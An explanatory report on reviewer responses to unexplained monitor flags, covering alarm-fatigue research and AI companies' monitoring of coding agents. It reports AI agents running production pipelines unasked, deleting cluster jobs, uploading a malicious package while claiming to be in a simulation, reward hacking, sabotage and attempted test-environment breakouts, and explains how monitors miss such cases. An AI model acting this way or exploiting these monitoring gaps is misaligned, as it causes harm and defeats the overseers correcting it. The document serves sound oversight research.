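# Whether People Ignore, Override or Trust Unexplained Flags from Automated Monitors

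## What a flag is and what a reviewer can do with it

Many organisations use monitors, which are software that watches more events than staff could and marks the few that look wrong. Hospitals use them to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, security teams to watch networks for intruders, and banks to screen payments for laundered money. AI companies use AI models to check the logs of other AI models' work. A flag is the mark a monitor puts on an event, which hospitals and security teams call an alert or an alarm. A reviewer is the person who receives the flag and decides what to do about it.

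Flags often arrive as just a score, a colour or a line in a queue. A flag is unexplained if it reaches its reader without the reason for it or the evidence behind it. Most of what researchers know about how people treat such flags comes from hospitals, security teams, banks and laboratory experiments with alarms. There is little evidence from AI companies. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, found only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about how they monitor their own agents after the fact.

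### From event to action

A coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs software by itself, step by step. Its transcript records the task, the commands it ran, the results and usually some written reasoning. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and write some tests. The agent fixes the bug, but then, without being asked, it also runs the company's full production pipeline, which costs money and changes live data in ways that are hard to reverse.

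This case comes from Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), in which the AI safety organisation had 16 models act as monitors. Each model read a transcript and scored the worst thing in it from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). A more elaborate chain of models, which had been told what failure to look for, had scored the production run 8. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but scored it 2, on the grounds that the fix was correct and the system was internal. Two newer Anthropic models scored it 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored it 7.

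A score becomes a flag only when somebody sets a threshold. If scores of 7 or above count as flags, as in Apollo Research's illustration, the transcript is flagged under GPT-5.5 but not under Sonnet 4.6. Apollo prefer scores to yes-or-no verdicts partly because scores let the organisation using the monitor choose the threshold, instead of the people who built it. Either way, the reviewer may have had no say in the choice of model or threshold, and may not know what either was.

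It is also not obvious what the number measures. Apollo's scale measures severity, and a 5 on it means moderate harm. The monitors in *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on using weaker models to monitor stronger ones, give a suspicion score from 0 to 100, which can be read as the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately. A 50 on that scale means complete uncertainty. A trivial slip that the agent certainly made would score high on suspicion and low on severity. A reviewer who sees only the number can easily mistake one measure for the other.

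Monitors also differ in what they read. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests monitors that look for reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without really doing it. In one condition the monitor sees the task and the agent's final report. In another it also sees the complete log of the agent's actions and their results. Without the log, the monitor relies on the agent's own account of its work, but a bare flag looks the same in both conditions.

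Flags that pass the threshold usually go through more software before they reach a reviewer. In its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a second stage that filters out common sources of false flags, summarises what remains and sends the most worrying cases to researchers, who read around 50 transcripts a week. Such filters can also remove correct flags. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged the exchanges both times, but neither case reached a person, probably because the company had designed the second stage for more serious risks.

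A flag can also fail to reach any review queue, which leaves reviewers no chance to ignore or trust it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a software setting on the platforms where outside contractors rated Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the setting turned off both the blocking of dangerous biology requests and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

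When a flag does reach a reviewer, they read the transcript or a summary and decide what to do. At Anthropic, a worrying case goes to the internal Slack, where staff decide how much to investigate it. They may then undo the damage, look for similar actions elsewhere, patch the security hole or change how the company trains its models. All of this happens after the agent has acted. In the example, the production pipeline has already run, so staff can only restore the data and narrow the agent's permissions.

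Even a reviewer's firm decision may not affect what the system does. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the rejected action stays possible, from an effective gate, where the rejection controls what the system can do next. An organisation with only advisory reviews could have excellent reviewers and still ship the changes they rejected.

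### Four responses

Four things can happen to a flag after a monitor raises it. The table shows the outcome of each, depending on whether the flag was correct.

| Response | The flag is correct | The flag is false |
|---|---|---|
| Not examined | The harm stands; nobody judged it | No harm; nobody judged it |
| Examined and overridden | Wrong: the reviewer dismissed a real problem | Right |
| Examined and acted on | Right | Wrong: the reviewer looked and was still misled |
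| Acted on without checking | Right, because the monitor was | Wrong: harmless work stops |

An ignored flag is one that nobody examines. Because no one has judged it, any fault lies with whoever set up or staffed the queue. A reviewer who overrides a flag has seen it and decided not to do what it calls for.

Reviewers have overridden flags that were correct. AI companies train models partly in practice environments, where a model attempts tasks and earns rewards, and a badly built environment can reward cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The paper also describes people acting on flags as intended. During a freeze of about a month that began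 in April 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and put them back only after they were fixed.

People may out of habit act on a flag without checking it, or a system may be designed to act before anyone checks. Automation bias is the habit of accepting an automated output without the checking one would otherwise do. An example of the design is a classifier that Anthropic built after its models got into real computer systems during tests. When the classifier detects an attempt to break out of a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The reviewer then has to decide whether the response was a mistake. If the agent really was breaking out, the fast response was worthwhile. If it was only trying to reach a file that the task required, the classifier has ended a legitimate run. This design is easy to defend for test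 runs because ending one by mistake does little harm, but stopping a hospital's drug order by mistake could do much more.

The most common statistic in this field is the override rate, the share of the flags reviewers see that they override, rightly or wrongly. It doesn't distinguish between the two cells in the table's second row. Careful reviewers with a poor monitor and careless reviewers with a good one could both override 90% of flags, and telling them apart requires knowing which flags were correct.

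### Three ways a flag can be unexplained

Sometimes even a monitor's designers do not know why it flagged a transcript, because a neural network can turn a transcript into a number without recording how. An early version of one of Anthropic's monitors gave verdicts without written reasoning, and the company later switched to a version that reasons in text first. The text helps, but it may not reflect the real cause of the verdict. In a later assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic (2026) cautioned that language models do not always write out all of their reasoning. The company has read a number of its monitors' reasoning traces and believes they are reasonably faithful, though this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

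A monitor can also flag the right transcript for the wrong reason. It might score a transcript highly because of an odd but innocent command at message 12 when the sabotage is at message 40. A reviewer who goes to message 12 finds nothing wrong and overrides a correct flag. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with this by generating artificial transcripts of misbehaviour with a list of the exact messages where it occurs, so that developers can see where a monitor should have fired.

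In other cases the reason exists, but the reviewer never gets it. In one design in *Back to Basics*, one monitor extracts the most suspicious passages and a second monitor then scores them. If the review queue shows only the score, the reviewer sees "83" but not the passages that produced it. Jarmak points out that a reviewer can look ineffective because the interface hid the evidence needed for judgement. A poor result in any study of human reviewers may therefore be due to the interface.

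Organisations also withhold reasons on purpose. Anthropic omits the details of its monitoring's known weaknesses from its public documents to keep them out of search results and the training data of future models. Nothing in its account suggests that it also withholds them from its own reviewers, but the same motive applies to any organisation that fears its staff, or the people they watch, would learn to stay just under a known threshold.

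The remaining possibility is that the reviewer has the reason but cannot check it. The run may be too long, since single runs in the incidents Anthropic assessed lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Records may also be missing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, recounts a case in which an agent outside the company's monitoring deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

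Reviewers can also miss problems when they have the full record. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gave human auditors complete transcripts of research in which an AI had committed sabotage, with three to six audits of each. Together, the audits at least partially identified 17 of the 33 sabotage mechanisms. Two AI models, with two audits per transcript, also found 17 each. A reviewer whose flag points to one passage presumably has an easier job than the human auditors, who had to search whole transcripts.

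The evidence may also mislead the reviewer. In the most serious of the four incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning, and they missed this incident because they relied on the model's claim that nothing real was at stake. A human reviewer who relies on the same reasoning could make the same mistake.

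These three problems call for different fixes. If a monitor's own designers cannot explain it, it needs to be replaced or studied. If the reason for a flag stays in the database, the fix is a better screen or a decision to share the reason. If nobody can check the reason, the fix is better logs, more time or more skilled people, not a longer explanation on the screen.

### How often a flag is correct

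Whether a reviewer should believe an unexplained flag depends heavily on the share of the monitor's flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value. This number is easy to get wrong. Two other measures are related to it: sensitivity, the share of bad events that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless events that it flags.

Take 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

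| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value is 90 divided by 10,089, or about 0.9%. Roughly one flag in 112 is correct. The monitor's two rates are not fanciful: Anthropic's monitors flagged around 90% of the transcripts in many of the company's test sets, and about 1% of its ordinary internal traffic. The figure of 100 bad transcripts in a million is invented for the example, and a good deal hangs on it. In general,

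positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the base rate is the share of all events that are bad. If 10,000 of the million transcripts were bad instead of 100, the same monitor would raise 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be about 48%. On a test set that is half bad and half harmless, it would be about 99%. So a monitor can look superb in testing and be wrong more than 99 times in 100 in use, without anyone having made an error in the testing. The usual slip is to hear that a monitor catches 90% of bad transcripts and conclude that a flagged transcript is 90% likely to be bad.

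Catching every bad transcript would raise the positive predictive value in the example only to about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 8%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

A single false positive rate also averages over very different harmless events. Honest failures may look far more like cheating than honest successes do, so *Hacking or Just Failing?* counts false alarms on honest failures separately. Its main criterion for a usable monitor allowed false alarms on up to 20% of them. A reviewer whose queue comes mostly from struggling agents would therefore see many more false flags than expected from the overall rate.

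Real searches can be more lopsided than the example. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. An AI model then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. Internet access is not misbehaviour in itself, so most of the flags were not strictly errors, but they all still had to be checked, and no team of people could have done that.

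A reviewer's accuracy doesn't show whether they can tell correct flags from false ones. In the worked example, someone who overrides every flag unread is right 99.1% of the time but misses all 90 bad transcripts that the monitor caught. Someone who acts on every flag stops all 90, but also stops 9,999 harmless pieces of work. Measuring whether reviewers can tell the difference requires both the share of correct flags that they act on and the share of false flags that they act on. GovAI have asked AI companies to publish something close to the first, which is how many planted attacks reviewers escalate once the attacks reach them. Measuring the second would require harmless cases in the same queue. A change that moves both shares together has only made people more obedient, if the shares rise, or more dismissive, if they fall. The question is which changes to a monitor, or to the procedures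 around it, make people act on correct flags without also acting on false ones.

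## When dismissing a flag is reasonable, and how people learn to do it

Whether a reviewer should dismiss a flag depends on how often the monitor's flags are right and on how the harm from ignoring a real problem compares with the harm from acting on a false alarm. A smoke detector could be worth obeying even if 99 of every 100 alarms were false, because waiting outside for ten minutes does far less harm than staying inside during a fire.

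### The cost threshold

Suppose that acting on a false flag costs c, mostly in harmless work stopped, and that dismissing a correct flag costs m, the harm that then goes ahead. If the flag has a chance p of being correct, acting on it costs (1 − p) × c on average, and dismissing it costs p × m. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > c ÷ (c + m).

A reviewer who knows only which monitor raised a flag has to set p to that monitor's positive predictive value, which was about 0.9% in the previous section's worked example.

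| How bad a missed harm is, compared with a needless stoppage | Act if the flag is at least this likely to be correct | What to do with a flag that is right 0.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | Dismiss it |
| 10 times as bad | 9.1% | Dismiss it |
| 100 times as bad | 0.99% | Dismiss it, narrowly |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.1% | Act on it |

The break-even point for this monitor is a harm about 111 times as bad as a stoppage. Reviewers only have to judge whether the harm is above or below that ratio, without valuing each mistake separately. Even that is hard for kinds of harm that nobody has seen yet.

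The timing of a flag also matters, because m covers only the harm that acting can still prevent. When the coding agent in the previous section ran the production pipeline without being asked, the flag came after the damage. If staff can undo only a tenth of the damage, a harm 1,000 times as bad as a stoppage counts as only 100 times as bad, and the 0.9% flag is no longer worth acting on.

The consequences of a mistake may be quite different for the reviewer and the organisation. Someone who stops a colleague's work hears about it the same day, while the harm from a missed problem may fall on somebody else months later. Suppose the reviewer bears all the harm from stopping harmless work (c) but only a hundredth of the harm from missing a real problem (m). If m is 1,000 times c, the organisation wants action on any flag with more than a 0.1% chance of being a real problem, but the reviewer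 is personally better off dismissing any flag with less than a 9.1% chance. Blame can also push reviewers towards acting on flags, if missing a real problem would end their career and stopping harmless work has no consequences for them.

The formula also leaves out the time it takes to read flags. At ten minutes each, the 10,089 flags in the example would take one person about 42 working weeks. Once a team has more flags than it can read, reading one means leaving another unread, so the team needs to decide which to read first. Acting on every flag without reading it would save that time, but c would be unlikely to stay constant, since the ten-thousandth stoppage probably hurts a company more than the first.

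Reviewers can often investigate a flag before deciding whether to dismiss it or act on it. Suppose a check always gives the right answer, and let k be the loss from making it. Checking is better than dismissing when k is less than p × m, and better than acting at once when k is less than (1 − p) × c. If m is 1,000 times c and k is a tenth of c, the average loss for the 0.9% flag is 8.9c from dismissing, about 1c from acting at once and 0.1c from checking. With these values, checking has the lowest average loss for any flag between 0.01% and 90% likely to be correct.

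That result depends heavily on a good check. The human auditors in the previous section missed about half of the sabotage mechanisms. If a reviewer also misses half of the real problems, checking the 0.9% flag costs about 4.6c on average, more than four times the cost of acting on it. A weak check can be worse than acting on the flag with no check, because it gives the reviewer a reason to let real problems through.

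### Learning from false flags

Reviewers seldom know what share of flags are correct. They estimate it from the flags they have seen, which misleads them when correct flags are rare. If 0.9% of flags are correct, about 40% of people who examine 100 flags will find no correct ones, so they will think the monitor is always wrong. If they then stop examining flags, they won't see the evidence that could change their minds.

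Carnation, Washington, lies downstream of a dam whose warning siren went off falsely eight times in four years. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, one resident recalls preparing to die at the first alarm and says she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. Yet even if one alarm in ten were genuine, eight false ones in a row would happen 43% of the time, so the run of false alarms is weak evidence about the siren. A one-in-ten chance of a 30-foot wave is ample reason to drive uphill.

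Psychologists call this loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. In the standard early work, *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) threatened people in his laboratory with painful shocks and then cancelled them. According to Nautilus, he found that every false alarm lowered the credibility of the warning system. But people can trust a warning less and still obey it. A 2023 online experiment, also described by Nautilus, measured behaviour. Over ten rounds of forecasts, participants spent points on protection against extreme seasons. Those whose forecasts were prone to false alarms bought less protection than those with more accurate forecasts.

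Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 undergraduates work on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect on Alarm Responses* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that about 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so those told that 75% of alarms were true responded to about 75% of them. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task changed response rates only modestly.

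This habit, called probability matching, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while a person who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If flags look alike and the costs are fixed, the right policy is to answer all of them or none, but only about 10% of the students did that.

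People also slow down before they stop responding. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people responded to warnings with different positive predictive values (the share of warnings that are correct). Responses were mostly immediate when this share was 39% or more and clearly slower when it was 25%. Even good detectors often fall below that level, so slow responses may be common.

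The most thorough of these experiments, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), complicates the account of matching. Students in a simulated chemical plant control room did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product and showed a green or red light for each. They had five seconds to send a container for rework or let it pass. In every group the system caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how many containers were bad, so that red lights were correct 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Participants practised with feedback and then saw the system's exact figures. A correct decision earned two points, and either kind of mistake lost two.

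In the first experiment, the 56 students had no way to check a container. By the second block of trials, the group whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while the groups at 70% and 90% responded to almost all. Students in the groups where half the alarms or fewer were correct varied widely, although their average response rates look a lot like probability matching. Of these 35 students, 16 had almost entirely stopped responding, 16 responded to some alarms, and three responded to practically all of them.

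A team's average override rate may not match how any of its members behave. A security team that overrides half its flags might consist of people who each weigh every flag, or of some who dismiss every flag and others who act on every flag, and these two teams need different remedies.

The 16 who stopped responding were also behaving sensibly under the experiment's scoring. Misses and false alarms were penalised equally, so dismissing every alarm earned the most points when fewer than 50% of alarms were true. It also left more time for the sums, and these groups did more of them. Manzey and colleagues accept that this is rational, "albeit not with respect to safety". Where misses do far more harm than false alarms and nobody can check the alarms, they advise giving operators binding orders to respond to every one, as airlines usually do with collision-avoidance alerts in the cockpit.

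### When people can check

The same researchers then gave another 80 students a way to check. A student could open a menu and wait for an image that showed for certain whether a container was bad. This took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do the sums.

The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, participants most often responded by checking, and none ignored nearly all of the alarms. Students whose alarms were right 10% of the time made the correct decision on 98% of them. Those whose alarms were right 90% of the time made the correct decision on 87%, because they trusted the alarms and skipped the check.

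With equal penalties, an alarm that is 10% likely to be correct is as worth checking as one that is 90% likely. But the students accepted a 10% chance of reworking a good container and would not accept the same chance of passing a bad one. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant story may have made misses feel worse, or that people forgive themselves more easily for a mistake made by following an alarm than for one made by ignoring it.

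What they call over-checking doesn't look very wasteful. In the 10% group, ignoring every alarm would have meant about four wrong decisions per hundred containers, a loss of roughly 17 points. In the groups whose alarms were right half the time or less, students who could check completed about 14 fewer sums per block than those who could not, a loss of about 21 points. If a miss had lost even slightly more points than a false alarm, checking would have saved more points than it lost.

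Two further experiments, each with 60 students, tested whether students would keep checking when checks took longer or they had more to do. They checked only a little less when a check took about 14 seconds instead of eight. Adding a third task reduced checking much more. The students with the worst alarm now ignored most of its warnings, and three of those 12 students ignored more than 90% of them. Students whose alarms were right 70% of the time mostly obeyed them without checking. The busy students had started to dismiss or trust alarms as a rule, as people with no way to check had done.

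This suggests that much of the harm from unexplained flags comes from the missing evidence, and that supplying it will help only if reviewers have time to look at it. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used flags about AI agents, real checks are rarely both quick and infallible, and even the worst alarm tested was right ten times as often as the monitor in the worked example.

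### Compliance and reliance

A monitor also affects what people do when it raises no flag. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested separating two kinds of trust. Compliance is acting when the monitor raises a flag, and reliance is assuming that all is well when it doesn't. In the experiment, students sorted items in a simulated production task using a warning light. They partly adjusted to how valid the warning was, but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout, especially when the warning was built into the display they were reading.

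In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because a monitor that never misses anything can be trusted completely when it is silent. Misses should reduce only reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published as a journal article in 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether this holds in practice. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately awkward gauge for system failures. Some had no help. The others had a spoken alert that was perfect, gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, or missed 32 of 40 failures. They knew which kind of error to expect.

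| Aid | Response time to a real failure when the alert sounded | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Misses did not reduce compliance, as the theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone alert responded to it as fast as those with a perfect one. False alarms damaged both kinds of trust. Students who got them responded slowly, and their joystick tracking was worse even before any alert had sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 98 for students with a perfect alert and 131 for those with no alert, which implies that they kept glancing at a gauge they could safely have ignored. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no alert.

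These students could still tell correct alerts from false ones, agreeing with 93% of the correct alerts and 35% of the false ones. Since they could read the gauge themselves, some of the extra time they took to respond may have been spent checking.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms might spread distrust to the silent periods because, among other reasons, frequent alerts may be distracting and false alarms, being more noticeable than misses, may make people distrust the whole system. But noticeability cannot be the full explanation, since Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, made the two errors equally visible and got a similar result. Their 60 students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with a red or green light before each image and feedback after it. When red lights were right 95% of the time, students relied on the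 green ones. When red lights were right 75% of the time, students gave the green lights no weight, although these were right 90% of the time in both groups. Changing the accuracy of the green lights had no effect on how students treated the red ones.

Students in all four of the experiment's groups were also less accurate than they would have been if they had obeyed the lights without looking at the images.

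Manzey and colleagues did not find that false alarms reduced reliance on green lights. In their first experiment, students relied on green lights whenever these were highly accurate, however many red lights were false. But the design made red lights more accurate as green ones became less so, and the researchers say the experiments were not built to detect such a spillover. On balance, the spillover seems real for at least some tasks, though it isn't always bad. A reviewer who distrusts a monitor's silence may look through unflagged transcripts and find what it missed, but this takes time from other work.

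### Cry wolf outside the laboratory

Air traffic controllers are a good test of whether people learn to ignore alerts, since they are experts who work with false alarms for years. Their software raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to examine 497 of these alerts from five American facilities and found that 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, as would be expected if controllers were learning to ignore alerts. Nor did they have more aircraft coming too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

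This is the best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect, but it contradicts the laboratory work less than it first seems to. Controllers can see the traffic on their radar, so they resemble Manzey's students who could check. Slightly more than half of their alerts were true, above the 39% at which Getty and colleagues saw prompt responses. A controller who has already turned an aircraft isn't really responding to the alert. With only five facilities to compare, a modest effect could also have gone unnoticed.

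Other counts from air traffic control show how hard the effect is to measure. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, many of which were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route facilities were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on how often and when controllers responded. This method is reasonable if controllers judge alerts well, but it cannot show whether they wrongly dismiss alerts, because a wrongly dismissed alert would tend to be counted as a nuisance.

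Some systems produce a far higher share of false alerts than the ones Wickens and colleagues studied. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of conflict alerts from a system in West Africa. Expert reviewers judged 313 of the 315 alerts to be false. Controllers there may respond differently from controllers whose alerts are real half the time.

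Research on the public is just as mixed. Nautilus reports that about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In a 2019 survey of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, residents of areas with many false alarms still reported some of the highest rates of seeking shelter. They were also very bad at estimating how often warnings were false. An earlier study linked high regional false alarm rates to more injuries and deaths. Neither result is conclusive, because the 2019 study relied on self-reports and the earlier one compared casualties across regions that may differ in other ways. Taking shelter is still the right response at those odds, since an hour in the basement is a minor inconvenience compared with being caught by a tornado.

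### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, also indicates how likely it is to be correct, for example by using one signal for "possible" and another for "likely". People can then act on the stronger signal and dismiss the weaker one, instead of responding to every alarm or ignoring them all.

Suppose the monitor in the worked example could sort its 10,089 flags into 1,000 "likely" ones, of which 60 are correct, and 9,089 "possible" ones, of which 30 are correct. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a needless stoppage, the best policy without grades is to dismiss every flag, for a total loss of 9,000c. With grades, reviewers can act on the "likely" flags alone. They then lose 940c from needless stoppages and 3,000c from missed harms, or 3,940c in total. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad, the best policy is to act on both groups,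 and if it is only ten times as bad, the best policy is to dismiss both. In those two cases the grades don't change the best policy, though they may change the order in which people read the flags.

AI monitors' scores could serve as grades. A suspicion score estimates p, while a severity score is closer to an estimate of m. Applying the threshold requires both, so a reviewer who sees only one score has to guess the other value.

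The evidence on whether graded alarms help is mixed. Manzey and colleagues cite later work from their own group in which likelihood alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other information. Results in aviation are less encouraging. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, studied cockpit traffic alerts with different thresholds and numbers of levels. They concluded that reducing misses justifies some extra false alarms, but did not settle whether graded alerts help. Colcombe ran four experiments for a dissertation and found that grading did not make up for the drawbacks of a lower alert threshold. One plausible reason for the difference is that a pilot with a traffic display can look at the other aircraft directly, and so has less need for an alarm that indicates how likely it is to be right.

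## Flags that nobody examines

A team that never misjudges a flag can still miss real problems if it runs out of time to read every flag. In the worked example, the monitor raises 10,089 flags, of which 90 are correct. Reviewers who make no mistakes but have time for only 1,000 flags, taken in no particular order, will find about nine of the 90. A team that reads every flag but recognises only half of the real problems will find 45.

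If reviewers pick flags at random, the share of bad events that an organisation catches is

share caught = sensitivity × share of flags examined × share of real problems recognised on examination.

This is 0.9 × 0.099 × 1, or about 9%, for the team that runs out of time, and 0.9 × 1 × 0.5, or 45%, for the careless team. Training would help the careless team a lot but wouldn't help the other team. Override rates, such as those hospitals report for drug alerts, can't show the difference because they leave out flags nobody saw.

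In hospitals, alarm fatigue means that staff who get too many alarms respond slowly or not at all. They may have learned from false alarms to disbelieve new ones, or they may not have enough time to respond. The term covers both causes, and field studies rarely separate them.

### Hospital monitors

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

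Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found 88.8% of them false. Even the true alarms seldom required action. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly rhythm, 502 were true, and 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes lasting 30 seconds or more, all of them life-threatening. Guidelines do not recommend drug treatment for shorter episodes.

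A few patients produced many of the alarms. One accounted for 45% of all the alarms the nurses judged, because the heart signal was weak in most of the electrical leads. Another set off 211 alarms an hour for six days, about half of them because a heart rate of 130 to 135 was just above the default limit of 130. A nurse could have raised that patient's limit to 150, but nobody did. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, suggest that competing demands and alarm fatigue may stop nurses from adjusting the settings, which would mean that the alarms take up time staff need to reduce them.

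Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not record how nurses responded to them. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, put up to six cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital and filmed 36 nurses over 210 hours. Most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, giving the room number and the word "monitor" but not what was wrong. Excluding technical faults, 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward called for any action.

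The researchers timed how long a nurse took to reach or look in on the patient when no clinician was in the room. They compared those times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response time | General ward, modelled response time | General ward, time until nurses had answered 75% of alarms |
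|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 57.6 min |

The last column is the most informative. On the ward, nurses answered half of the alarms within about eight to twelve minutes in all three groups. But in the group with the most alarms, a quarter of them waited nearly an hour or longer. This looks more like nurses leaving some alarms unattended than slowing down in general. However, the group contained only 58 alarms, so a few afternoons of slow responses could have produced the pattern.

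The study was also too small to adjust for workload or how ill the children were. A nurse may have been slow because she was busy with another patient, or because she had learned that this child's monitor went off whenever the child moved.

The same group filmed 38 nurses for a larger study published in 2017. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* reports that 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable and that the median response took 10.4 minutes. But nurses reached patients with lethal-arrhythmia alarms in 1.2 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours if the increase compounds.

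So these nurses were choosing which alarms to answer rather than becoming desensitized to all of them, and they chose well at least for the most serious type. They could probably recognize those alarms by ear, because monitors can give the most serious alarms a distinctive sound, as the ones in Drew and colleagues' units did. A reviewer can't prioritize flags this way if they all look the same.

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. A survey this small could easily have missed a real difference.

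### Security teams

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The title comes from a lead analyst who said 99% of alarms were false, "but we still have to look at them". Another analyst said that when a badly written rule constantly raises alarms, "nobody's got the time to review all of them".

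Many of these alarms were what the analysts called benign triggers, in which the rule matched exactly what its designers intended but the activity was legitimate. One centre had a customer that sold drop tables, a kind of folding table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analyst could not switch the rule off, because a real attack would set off the same alarm.

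Firms that monitor other companies' networks have a further reason to raise doubtful alarms. Their analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they feared fines, or looking incompetent, if they failed to report something that turned out to be real. Passing on every alarm protects the firm but leaves the customer to deal with them all.

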